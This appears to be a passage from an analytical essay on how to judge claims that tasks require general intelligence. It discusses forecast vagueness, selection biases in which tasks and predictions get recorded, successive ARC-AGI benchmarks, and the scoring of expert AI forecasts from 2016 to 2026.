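Predictions of every kind are often vague. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them, first because they were often worded too imprecisely to judge. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to check, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that only did well on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess.

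Forcing such statements into a common format can introduce new errors. Muehlhauser commissioned a study of several hundred old forecasts, and its analysts treated each as a prediction of when something would first happen. According to the notes in Open Philanthropy's copy of the article, they scored a 1975 forecast as 13 years off because it described the antennas that space stations on Earth would have in 1985, and those antennas had been in place since 1972. They also included a forecast that fusion power would *not* be a significant source of energy in 2000, which has no arrival date to score. AI-completeness claims would fit this format no better, since they give only an order of events.

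It is more honest to leave the vague claims unscored and report how much they could change the result. Suppose a list has 40 AI-completeness claims, of which 12 have been refuted, 10 are precise and still open, and 18 are too vague to score.

| What one does with the 18 vague claims | Fallen | Total | Share fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 12 | 22 | 55% |
| Count them all as open | 12 | 40 | 30% |
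| Count them all as fallen | 30 | 40 | 75% |

The figure of 55% is right for the precise claims, but it holds for the whole list only if vague claims fall about as often as precise ones, and nothing in the data shows that they do. Without that assumption, we can say only that between 30% and 75% of the claims have fallen. In general, if F of N claims are known to have fallen and V are vague, the share that has fallen lies between F/N and (F + V)/N. The width of this range is V/N, here 45 percentage points, so a longer list narrows it only if a smaller proportion of its claims are vague.

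Claims made precise after the fact are a particular reason to distrust the 55%. Suppose 4 of the 12 fallen claims were vague remarks that somebody made precise only after a machine had succeeded. Then the share of precise claims that have fallen drops to 8 out of 18, or 44%. With 22 claims now counted as vague, the range widens to between 20% and 75%.

Careful reading can narrow the range again. Muehlhauser points out that one can still judge an imprecise forecast if every reasonable interpretation gives the same verdict. If 5 of the original 18 vague claims have fallen on every reasonable reading and 4 are open on every reasonable reading, only 9 remain in doubt. Between 17 and 26 of the 40 claims have then fallen, or roughly 43% to 65%.

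For new claims, one can name a judge in advance and predict the verdict. The forecasting site Metaculus did this when it asked whether two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. It named two people to decide, and a panel of three physicists in case they disagreed. Muehlhauser warns that this can be prohibitively expensive, and the forecaster then has to predict the judges' psychology as well as the technology.

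## How do tasks and claims get onto the list?

Precise wording makes it possible to score an AI-completeness claim, but a claim gets onto the list only if somebody cares enough about the task to make a claim about it and to try to automate it. The claim must also appear where later writers will find it.

### Which tasks attract attention

Mitchell's division of tasks, in which the things people do without thinking are hard for machines, is a version of Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now usually state the paradox more broadly: what is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. If this rule were reliable, one could use how hard people find a task to predict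 whether the claim that it is AI-complete would soon be disproved.

Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, then look for a pattern. The result would depend on the sample, and he thinks researchers have in effect sampled from only two of the four possible combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines.

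| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Picking hit songs; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers automate tasks like tic-tac-toe every day, and nobody remarks on it. Picking hit songs gets little serious research because there is almost no progress to report. Researchers are interested in soccer because human players show that the skill is possible, and in web search because a better tool is worth a lot of money. Anyone who considers only soccer and web search will see a strong pattern.

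Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 in each cell, so that difficulty for people says nothing about difficulty for machines. If researchers talk about 50 tasks from each of the two interesting cells and 5 from each of the others, the correlation among the tasks they talk about is

(5 × 5 − 50 × 50) / (55 × 55) ≈ −0.82,

where −1 would mean that the two difficulties were always opposite and 0 that they were unrelated. The examples also change over time. Narayanan points out that people used to cite computer vision in support of the paradox, and stopped after object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. A rule will go on looking right if people drop the examples that stop fitting it.

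This objection is weaker against Moravec's own sentence than against the popular rule, because he compared two particular groups of tasks, which doesn't require a sample of all tasks. His comparison also refutes the assumption that whatever is hard for a person must be at least as hard for a machine, since a few large exceptions are enough to do that. But exceptions show only that difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for machines, and using the popular rule to predict the next success requires the two to be inversely related.

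The best-known claims to have fallen, about chess and Go, concern tasks that are hard for people but turned out to be manageable for machines. Nobody calls a game as easy as tic-tac-toe AI-complete, so it never gets onto the list. A claim that reading undeciphered scripts is AI-complete could stand for decades because nobody seriously attempted the task. A Kaplan–Meier estimate would count all those years as survival, even though the claim was never tested.

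### Early successes and measurable tasks

People can call a task AI-complete only while machines can't do it, so tasks that are solved quickly never get onto the list. For example, programmers built working search engines within a few years of the web's creation, which left little time for anyone to claim that searching it required general intelligence.

The effect can be large. Suppose machines master 100 tasks after 2 years and another 100 after 40, and each unsolved task has a 2% chance per year of being called AI-complete. About 4 of the quick tasks will be called AI-complete (1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04), compared with about 55 of the slow ones (1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55), so most of the claims will be about slow tasks. This matters more for judging how quickly machines learn tasks in general than for judging a new AI-completeness claim, because the new claim comes from the same process.

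Measurability biases the record more, because it affects both whether a claim gets counted and whether it is refuted. A match against a champion or a score on a test gives a success a date and makes it news. It also gives a machine something to learn from. Narayanan suggests that AI got good at chess partly because a program can play enormous numbers of games and find out at once who won, whereas nothing can grade millions of legal arguments immediately and accurately. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, similarly argues that current reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and their answers can be checked exactly.

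Suppose people have made 100 AI-completeness claims, 40 of them about measurable tasks. Of those 40, 20 have fallen, and of the other 60, 6 have fallen, so 26% of all the claims have fallen. A list that includes all 40 claims about measurable tasks but only 10 of the others, one of which has fallen, will show 21 out of 50, or 42%. Adding more claims won't correct this if they are also mostly about measurable tasks. Counting the two groups separately will. A new claim about bringing up a child would then get a base rate of 10%, and one about a board game would get 50%.

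### ARC-AGI and its replacements

The ARC-AGI puzzles are an example of how a test gets new versions once machines can pass it. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019, with a paper defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid of a pair into the other. Chollet made every puzzle different so that a program could not succeed by memorising, as he thought programs had done at games such as Go. ARC Prize announced the second version on 24 March 2025 and the third on 25 March 2026.

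| Version | What the solver has to do | An early score | Best score by 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few grids | About 20%, by the winner of a 2020 contest | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with several steps of reasoning | 24%, by the winner of the 2025 contest | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game | 0.5%, by the best model at launch | 100% |

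The first version lasted about five years, and the third lasted about five months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 for GPT-5.6 in early July 2026, 30% for Claude Opus 5 later that month, and 99.95% for GPT-6 at the start of September. (GPT-6 needed the setup that let it keep its reasoning between moves.)

ARC Prize is open about replacing its tests. Its paper describes the series as a measure of the gap between current AI and AGI, and calls this gap "definitionally a moving target". As a result, machines usually do badly on the newest test and have come to do well on the older ones. An optimist can say that machines end up passing every ARC test, and a sceptic can say that there has always been another simple test for them to fail. Both have been roughly right so far, largely because ARC Prize keeps replacing the test. The difficulty of finding each new test would be more informative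 than either observation.

ARC Prize's next test may have to be of a different kind. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes being hard for AI and easy for people as an important characteristic of the puzzles. After GPT-6 Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI), neither of which is easy for most people. If ARC Prize can no longer find tasks that ordinary people do easily and the best models can't do, that would be more informative than another score of 100%.

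Selection also explains the "easy for people" part. ARC Prize tested each ARC-AGI-3 game on ten people and considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore follows from how the games were chosen, and would be true even if eight of the ten people failed a particular game. ARC Prize also rejected levels that a program could solve by random moves more than once in 10,000 attempts.

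Before launch, ARC Prize expected that machines would need many more moves than people even when they won, and that this would continue to distinguish them from people. It never said that only an AGI could solve the current games. The prediction failed when Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reported this itself, and it would otherwise be hard to know that anyone had made the prediction.

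Fame also makes a test more likely to be solved. The 2024 ARC Prize contest offered over a million dollars and drew 1,430 teams, and the 2025 contest drew slightly more. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that recent models have probably trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their makers intended it. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on the older puzzles, the model's reasoning used the right colour for each number in the grids, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. Change management for biomedical ontologies, another task that someone has called AI-complete, has no such prize, and models presumably haven't trained on it in the same way. If it remains unsolved, that is weaker evidence of difficulty than it would be for a famous test.

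### Questions that a model got wrong

Some tests select questions directly by how machines did on them. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 specialist questions, excludes any question that a model answered correctly during testing, according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity’s Last Exam*. This guaranteed low scores at launch, at least for the models used in the filtering.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google started from questions that some model had already got wrong. They kept those that were simple and relatable and had "Shock Value", meaning that a leading model's failure is surprising. They then wrote close variants of each, for a total of 544 questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

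Choosing questions because models got them wrong can make occasional lapses look like a fixed inability. Suppose a model answers each of 10,000 easy questions correctly 97% of the time, with its errors falling at random. It will miss about 300 on any one pass. If those 300 become a test, the model's score is 0% on that pass but about 97% on the next. The five best models in fact scored 96% to 98% on a single try. We would expect such scores if many of the original failures were lapses, though these models may also have been better than the ones used to choose the questions.

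Kelly and colleagues were looking for lapses, and they found that the top five models averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants of the same question. This is a good reason not to trust a model blindly, but it doesn't identify a task that machines can't do.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. This is limited support for Moravec, because the researchers deliberately took their questions from the cell of Narayanan's table that is easy for people and hard for machines, and the percentage depends partly on how many picture questions they included. Extra time to reason also helped the models much less with pictures than with text. This is better evidence because the researchers had chosen both kinds of question in the same way.

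Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the company opened a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that leading models still fail. Because the prizes are for failures, a list of the winning entries would not show how many easy tasks the models do well.

Claims about such tests can also disappear when somebody updates a web page. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles, had the motto that everyday human reasoning "Still Surpasses" the leading models. Its makers have now crossed out those two words, along with the statement that people outperformed every model with a score of 83.7%. The human score comes from nine participants. If the makers had deleted the text instead, later visitors would not have known there was a claim to score.

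### The chart of benchmarks reaching human level

In 2021 Douwe Kiela and colleagues published a chart that people often use to show how quickly AI overtakes us. It has a line for each of several well-known benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems, and each line climbs towards a horizontal line that marks human performance. To put different tests on one scale, the chart sets the first machine score at −1 and the human score at 0:

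plotted value = (score − human score) / (human score − first score).

On this scale, −1 is the first program's score and 0 is the human score. If the first program scored 60% and people score 90%, a program that scores 75% appears at −0.5. Machines took more than a decade to go from −1 to 0 at reading handwritten digits, and about a year on GLUE, a collection of language tests.

The chart is good evidence that machines now catch up with people on new benchmarks much faster than they used to, but it has several gaps as evidence about AI-completeness claims. A task can appear only if it has a numerical score, a human score to compare with, and enough popularity for researchers to keep trying, so bringing up a child, for example, has no line. The chart also favours tests on which machines made progress, because a benchmark that researchers abandoned when nothing worked is unlikely to have become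 well known.

Machines can also cross the human line on a benchmark without settling a claim of AI-completeness. They crossed it in 2015 on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, but the Jargon File's claim about vision is still open. Most of the lines on the chart don't correspond to any such claim. For example, few people, if any, had said that reading handwritten digits would take general intelligence.

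### Which predictions people write down

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives five reasons why people record predictions that human-level AI will arrive early more often than predictions that it will arrive late. Most apply in some form to AI-completeness claims, though they don't all bias the record in the same direction.

People like to say things that they think others don't believe. AI Impacts notes that "homeopathy works" gets more search results than "homeopathy doesn't work", though this probably doesn't reflect what most people think. This tendency favours very early and very late dates in predictions about AI. It also favours AI-completeness claims that somebody might dispute, such as Mueller's about daydreaming, over claims that almost everyone accepts, such as one about governing a country. If the unstated claims are mostly true, the recorded ones will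 turn out to be false more often than the unstated ones.

People argue most about tasks that machines seem close to doing, such as driving, and AI-completeness claims about those tasks are the most likely to be refuted soon. Forecasts of human-level AI have a similar selection effect, because someone who expects it in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a century. That reason doesn't apply directly to AI-completeness claims, which have no date.

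The third reason is an error by the people who collect predictions. Mitch Kapor bet the futurist Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and one collection recorded a prediction by Kurzweil but none by Kapor. The same collection had several predictions of exactly 70 years. They came from a group that had apparently been asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. The collectors kept only the "within 70 years" answers, so the year in the question largely determined the year in the record.

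Like Kapor's side of the bet, AI-completeness claims say what machines will not do before something else happens, so a collection of arrival dates leaves them out. The tally has the opposite gap because it omits people who said a narrow technique would be enough, as Ed Hovy did about Winograd schemas. Omitting them doesn't change the share of AI-completeness claims that have proved wrong, but it makes experts as a group look more mistaken than they were.

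Even a careful collector can't record claims that people never state. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will write about something else. Similarly, a writer who thinks that nursing needs general intelligence may describe the hospitals of 2050 with human nurses and never explain why. This bias hides AI-completeness claims, including any that are true.

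The last reason is that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and the most optimistic of those are more likely to work on AGI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that AGI researchers typically expect human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers do. For statements made since 2000, the median dates were 2033 and 2051. AI Impacts infers that the experts are probably too optimistic, but grants that the AGI researchers may know more. If Brockman is right that the AGI era began in 2026, both medians were too late, and the AGI researchers were closer despite their apparent bias.

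It's unclear how this would affect AI-completeness claims, because people who build general systems have a reason to think difficult tasks require them, while people who build specialised tools have a reason to think they don't. A record dominated by either group would be biased, but nobody seems to have measured the bias.

### The MIRI data set

The collection with these errors belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

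AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleanup that reduced the collection from 95 entries to 65. The group removed duplicates, survey results entered as if they were one person's prediction, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also removed entries that weren't about general intelligence and some biased data it could not repair, and added a few predictions that the original collectors had missed.

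The cleaning changed the dates only a little. The average moved from 2040 to 2046, and the median stayed at 2030. Even many duplicates may barely move a median if they are spread across the range, but each one adds a failure to a tally. If the MIRI entries had been failed AI-completeness claims, the cleaning would have removed almost a third of the record.

AI Impacts also changed the format to include predictions that human-level AI would not arrive by a given year. For each person it recorded, where possible, a year by which they thought human-level AI more likely than not, and a year by which they thought it less likely than not. Someone who says AI will not arrive by 2080 supplies only the second. A similar format would suit AI-completeness claims, with one column for tasks a person thinks need general intelligence and another for tasks they think don't.

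AI Impacts then compared public statements with surveys of similar people. In three of seven comparisons, the survey gave a later date, by 7, 11 and 23 years. In one it gave a date 2 years earlier, and in the other three it fell within the range of the statements. The surveys' dates were later by an average of about 10 years excluding those last three comparisons, or under 6 years counting them as zero. AI Impacts calls the gap "on the order of a decade" on one page and less than a decade on another.

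Both figures are rough, because the groups were small (16 AI researchers and 13 AGI researchers among the statements since 2000) and one set of interviews appears on both sides of the comparison. But the difference is in the direction we would expect if people with surprising views are more likely to volunteer them. Surveys reduce this problem because everyone answers the same question, as in the 2016 expert survey, which used a fixed list of tasks. A comparable survey about AI-completeness would have to include dull tasks as well as famous ones.

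### Three groups and some bad quotations

Muehlhauser looked at who had made the 65 predictions and found that 46 of them, about 70%, came from three sources. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012.

The three groups were also easy for the collectors to find. MIRI had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of the 1990s futurists had co-founded MIRI. Muehlhauser suspects that people with friends in machine learning would have gathered a rather different set of forecasts. While reading for his own study, he found several suitable forecasts that the collectors had not included.

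He also found that some of the most famous quotations were unreliable. Simon's 1960 remark about machines doing any work a man can do sounds less sweeping in context. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine is a worse case. In it, Brad Darrach quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Other researchers said that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place, and the article gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. But in 1967 Minsky had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, a claim that is nearly as bold and much better documented.

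Cautious people left fewer quotations. Most early AI publications contain nothing about how fast the field would move, and Muehlhauser thinks the sceptics may have had less reason to write about it than the optimists. One of the few sceptics he found was the mathematician Claude Shannon, who said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might require a different type of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had a simple, easily described function.

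That is a fair description of the neural networks that now do both tasks, although they run on fairly conventional chips, so Shannon was wrong if he meant the hardware. His claim about what a hard task would require was fairly accurate. People who collect mistaken predictions about AI therefore have no reason to include it, and it is rarely mentioned alongside Bar-Hillel's remarks about translation.

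### The spreadsheet error about experts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, seemed to show that experts predict AI no better than anyone else. If so, it would hardly matter whether an AI-completeness claim came from a leading researcher or a journalist. They divided the 95 dated predictions in the MIRI collection into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts, and found the two groups "indistinguishable". Of these, 21 expert predictions and 13 non-expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future.

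The division was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. It did have columns for how each person had made the prediction, including one headed "expert authority". As far as Grace could tell, this meant either that an expert had relied on intuition without giving reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on experts. Exactly 62 entries had this label and 33 did not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

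An expert who gave an argument could therefore end up among the non-experts, as the AGI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel did, while the journalist Darrach was in the group labelled expert. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and two others appeared in both groups, which makes the similarity between the groups less surprising.

Grace's post includes a recount by Armstrong that sorts people by what they actually worked on.

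| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The recount removes the evidence that expertise made no difference, but it doesn't show that experts were more accurate, because it compares only what people predicted.

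A striking story about bad predictions can easily keep circulating after someone has corrected it, as the original finding did. Nine years after the correction, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) cited a later printing of Armstrong and Sotala's work in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, and repeated that expert predictions "are indistinguishable from non-expert predictions". In the same passage, they quoted Simon's 1960 sentence as a failed forecast, without the context that made Muehlhauser doubt it. They were arguing only that one should be uncertain about when AGI will arrive, which doesn't depend on either example.

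*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, was more careful. It cites Armstrong and Sotala only for the tendency to predict AGI 15 to 25 years away, and warns that the data set was small. That finding mostly holds, since Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others".

### Lists of missed deadlines

People who think AI is overhyped have their own list. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* gives 29 predictions that 29 notable people made between 1950 and 2025. The deadlines had all passed by 28 August 2026. The predictions include a car executive's promise of vehicles without pedals by 2021 and a forecast that private car ownership would all but end in large American cities by 2025.

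The list admits only failed predictions, so all 29 on it were wrong. It also has one entry per person, so someone who made twenty forecasts and got nineteen right would appear once, as having been wrong. Keenable says that the list is not a census and marks some entries as doubtful. The list includes a quotation that Minsky disputed, with a note saying so, and a forecast that Shane Legg had stated as a probability. Of the 12 entries from the last decade, only Brooks's was too pessimistic. He had predicted that by 2020 the press would be reporting the end of the deep-learning era.

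Like the tally, Keenable's list admits only failures. The tally collects mistaken claims that machines could not yet do something, while Keenable's list mostly collects mistaken predictions that they soon would. Someone could use the tally to argue that a narrow system will probably do the next task, and Keenable's list to argue that it probably won't do so by the predicted date.

Failure also means something different on each list. A refuted AI-completeness claim stays refuted, whereas a missed deadline leaves open whether the thing will happen a year later or never. Chess could go on both lists. Simon expected a computer champion thirty years too early, while Hofstadter thought that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. Someone who read only the missed deadlines would conclude that people had expected too much of chess computers, and someone who read only the tally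 would conclude the opposite.

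## How have complete lists of dated AI predictions turned out?

A few groups have fixed a list of predictions in advance and later scored every item, which avoids the one-sidedness of the tally and of lists of missed deadlines. Their predictions give dates, probabilities or test scores. None is a claim that a task needs general intelligence, so the share that came true is not a base rate for AI-completeness claims. (Lists of tasks proposed as marks of general intelligence come closer.) Still, these complete records show errors in both directions, and the direction depends a good deal on the kind of task.

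### The 32 tasks of 2016

One of the oldest complete lists of dated AI predictions comes from the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would manage 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, winning the World Series of Poker and composing a song good enough for the US Top 40. Each researcher received four tasks at random, so they couldn't choose the ones they had most to say about, as people do when they make predictions in public.

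AI Impacts called a task "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to, and told the researchers to ignore whether any lab would choose to. This definition sensibly allows for tasks that nobody bothers to automate, but it makes the forecasts harder to check, since a lab that never tried leaves no evidence of whether it could have succeeded.

Some of the researchers gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. For folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee, the median answers were 2, 5.5 and 10 years. Other researchers gave the chance that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

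Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the first set of answers six and a half years after the survey. Allowing a year for a lab to build a feasible system, he estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be feasible within five and a half years. He judged that machines had publicly done 10 and not the other 22.

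The totals match well partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. According to the table Levermore published, eight tasks had at least an even chance of being done by then. Machines had done four of them: winning at poker, sorting long lists, grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects and answering factual questions. They had not done the other four, which were beating the best players at StarCraft and at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. The researchers had expected too much of machines in games and robotics. Machines had also done six tasks, mostly involving language and code, that the researchers considered less likely than not.

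### How good were the forecasts?

Levermore also gave the researchers a Brier score, which is the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes:

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Here pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

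One published version of Levermore's article gives the researchers a score of 0.19 and another gives 0.21, which is the figure his method produces from his table. He called their forecasts fairly good and tested them by changing the dates. If the researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or to come 1.5 times sooner, they would have scored between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the version. When he randomly shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score was 0.31, so the researchers seem to have known something about which tasks would come first.

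A harder comparison is with a forecaster who knew nothing about the individual tasks but expected 9 of the 32 to be done, and so gave each a 28% chance. That forecaster would have scored 0.22. By this standard, the researchers' knowledge of particular tasks helped them only a little.

Levermore acknowledged several weaknesses in his assessment. He counted only what labs had made public, which probably made his count of successes too low. Several of his verdicts were subjective, and he gave a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 completed tasks. He also rounded the forecasts down to the nearest probability the researchers had been given, so a task with a 10% chance at 3 years and a 50% chance at 10 counted as 10% at 5.5 years. This made the researchers look more cautious than they were. Accuracy over five years may also be weak evidence of accuracy over forty.

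AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, kept all the 2016 tasks, whether or not they thought machines had already done them. Critics noticed that researchers in the 2022 survey put several tasks years away that machines had already done, or did a few months later when ChatGPT came out. Grace and colleagues compared the forecasts for 18 of the tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later.

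This is a fair criticism of the researchers' reliability, since many of them apparently didn't know what machines outside their own specialty could do. But it doesn't justify removing finished tasks from the list. If AI Impacts had removed them, nobody would have learned how out of date the respondents' knowledge was.

### The same tasks in December 2026

The ten years covered by the forecasts have now passed, and the forecasts differed depending on how the question was asked. Researchers who named the year when each task would have an even chance of being feasible put it within ten years for 28 of the 32 tasks. Their answers imply that about 18 tasks would be feasible by 2026. Researchers who gave probabilities for fixed dates were more cautious, and their ten-year probabilities add up to an expected 12.9 feasible tasks. For example, the first group gave AI an even chance of producing a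 Top 40 song within ten years, while the second group gave it a 27.5% chance.

The table compares the more cautious forecasts with the state of each task in December 2026. All the verdicts are the author's own judgement, even where they agree with Levermore's.

| Kind of task | Number expected | Done | Disputed | No public success as worded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and speech (10) | 4.2 | 7: ordinary translation, transcription, reading aloud, three kinds of question answering, a school history essay | 3: a new language from one parallel text, speech translation learned from subtitled films, telephone banking | 0 |
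| Images (3) | 1.3 | 3: grouping unfamiliar objects, recognising an object after one picture, showing a filmed scene from a new angle | 0 | 0 |
| Maths, code and physics (5) | 1.3 | 4: the Putnam contest, sorting long lists, simple Python, working out the laws of a virtual world | 1: choosing and proving publishable theorems | 0 |
| Games (8) | 3.9 | 2: poker, all Atari games | 2: any game after ten minutes' play, explaining a machine's moves | 4: StarCraft from video, Angry Birds, Go with only a human's amount of practice, Atari games after 20 minutes' training |
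| Robots (3) | 1.4 | 0 | 1: winning a 5 km race | 2: folding laundry, assembling any LEGO set |
| Songs and fiction (3) | 0.9 | 0 | 2: a Top 40 song, a convincing fake by a given artist | 1: a bestselling novel or story |

Some of these verdicts are easy to challenge. "All Atari games" counts as done because DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the standard human score on the 57 usual test games in 2020, though Levermore marked the task as not done. He counted explaining a machine's moves as done, but it is disputed here because a language model can easily produce a fluent explanation, and showing that the explanation is complete is much harder. The theorem task is disputed because machines now prove publishable theorems, but the survey also required them to come up with the theorems, and people posed most of the problems that machines have solved. Unfamiliar games are a similar case because GPT-6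 Astra won the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people, but those are small puzzles, and the survey meant any computer game.

AI has therefore done between 16 and 25 of the 32 tasks (50% to 78%). The cautious wording implied 12.9, which is below this range, and the other wording implied 18, which is within it. A list of AI's successes since 2016 would include only those 16 to 25 tasks, and would suggest that AI does every task people list as hard within ten years.

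The totals again hide large errors. On these verdicts, the Brier score of the ten-year probabilities is between 0.26 and 0.39, depending on how one settles the disputed tasks, so the researchers would have done better to say 50% for everything. Of their two worst errors among the tasks with clear verdicts, one forecast was far too low and the other far too high. They gave a 5% chance that a machine would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, and when asked with the other wording, they gave 2051 as the year by which the chance would reach 50%. By July 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI forecasting, several systems had perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and more impressive results followed that autumn. They gave a 90% chance for Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult.

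Counting Angry Birds as a miss may be unfair to the forecasters, since a leading lab could perhaps have won at it with a year's work but had other priorities. The same goes for StarCraft. If both were feasible, the best possible score improves to 0.22. But nobody can check this, and the same assumption could excuse almost any forecast that came too early. This excuse doesn't work for the robot tasks, because companies have spent heavily on household robots and still have none that folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee.

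### Forecasts one to four years ahead

Newer lists cover shorter periods and mostly use benchmark scores, which leave less room for argument about the result. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. They were hardly typical, since half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, according to Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the results. The median forecasts for five tests related to AI research turned out as follows.

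| Test | Known score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

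The forecasters were close on two tests, too cautious on two and too optimistic on one. Epoch AI suggests that some of them underestimated Cybench because they expected labs to avoid publishing high scores for hacking. Some reasoned that labs were training their models specifically for the test on software faults.

The accuracy on FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and partway through, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, this score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast among people who had answered before the announcement. The median for the whole survey combines their forecasts with those of people who had seen the news.

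Forecasts made in 2022 were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that year for experts in various fields and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

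The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a monthly panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both expected 3 to 4 hours by the end of the year. METR recorded 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

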